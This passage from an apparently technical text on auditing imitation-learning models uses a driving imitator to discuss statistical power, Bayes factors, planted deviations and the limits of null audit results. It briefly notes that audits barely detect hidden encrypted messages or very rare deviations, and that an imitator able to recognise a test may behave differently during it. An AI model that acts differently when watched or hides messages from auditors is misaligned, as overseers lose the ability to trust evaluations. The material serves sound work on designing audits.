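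The factor treats all null results alike, but the accuracy contains more information. Suppose the deviation would give this classifier an accuracy of 52%. On 10,000 held-out episodes, neither an observed accuracy of 50.2% nor one of 50.8% is significant at the 5% level, but the first multiplies the odds of the deviation by about 0.002 and the second by about 0.2. An auditor should therefore report the accuracy as well as the verdict.

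The factor also depends on how realistic the planted deviations were. Say the auditor is 90% sure that the power is 0.99, but sees a 10% chance that the planted episodes were unrealistic and the true power is only 0.05. The probability of missing the deviation is then

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.104,$$

so the factor is about 0.11 instead of 0.01. A second null result from new episodes and the same kind of classifier lowers the combined factor only to about 0.10.

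### Which deviations deserve a power measurement

An auditor can measure power against only a few deviations, so they should be ones that imitation training could plausibly produce. These are reasonable candidates for a driving imitator:

| Deviation | How training could produce it | A way to plant it |
|---|---|---|
| Odd reactions after small errors of its own | Skilled drivers seldom drift, so demonstrations contain few recoveries | Let an early checkpoint take over after the car has drifted |
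| Inconsistent style within an episode | The imitator blends many people and forgets its earlier choices | Join parts of episodes by cautious and bold drivers |
| Too much of the most common behaviour | The imitator favours the likeliest actions | Repeat typical episodes and leave out unusual ones |
| Missing emergency reactions | The training data contain very few | Remove the emergency stops from one sample |
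| Expert manoeuvres without the skill | The imitator copies the decision but can't execute it as well | Add small steering errors during fast lane changes |

Audits have already found problems similar to some of these. Smart Reply overused stock phrases, and the simulated users of the mental health chatbot became easier to recognise as their sessions went on. The problem in the last row may be the most dangerous, because the decision to overtake looks human until the car fails to complete the manoeuvre.

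If developers used reinforcement learning after imitation, the list should also include any non-human behaviour the reward might encourage. For example, a driving model rewarded for short journey times might leave smaller gaps to other cars than any human does.

A random half of all episodes and an encrypted message to Bob don't belong on the list. The audit's power against them is about equal to its false positive rate, so a null result barely changes their odds. Confidence that they are absent has to come from knowing how the developers trained the imitator and who had access to the data.

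### Beyond the audited episodes

A null result applies only to the situations in the audit. *A Statistical Turing test for generative models* (Helm, Priebe and Yang, 2023) defines the difference between human and machine output relative to an evaluation context, so the difference may change with the context even when the machine stays the same.

The imitator that deviates in a tenth of foggy episodes does so in only one ordinary rollout in 1,000, but it would deviate in 3% of journeys in a region where 30% of them are foggy. More generally, if no situation is more than $k$ times as common in use as it was in the audit, deviations can be at most $k$ times as common. If the audit contained no snow, there is no such $k$, and the result provides no evidence about how the imitator drives in snow. Deploying the imitator can also create situations that nobody recorded, for example when other drivers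 learn that it always gives way.

The result also applies only to the frozen imitator. Further training, a new system prompt or a memory that persists between episodes produces a different $Q$. A small update may well leave behaviour almost unchanged, and the auditor can test this by comparing rollouts from before and after the update. This comparison can be much more sensitive than the original audit because rollouts from both versions are easy to collect.

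A deviation too rare for an audit to detect can still occur many times in use, even if only the number of episodes changes. Suppose a deviation occurs in one rollout out of 10,000 and the audit holds out 5,000 rollouts. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains the deviation. Even an ideal classifier needs at least five occurrences to detect the difference, and the chance of that many is about 0.02%. The imitator would therefore pass about as often as a perfect one, yet the deviation would occur about 100 times over a million episodes of use. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor would need about 67,000 held-out episodes per class and a classifier that flags nothing else.

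An imitator that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, so audit rollouts should come from conditions that the imitator can't distinguish from ordinary use.
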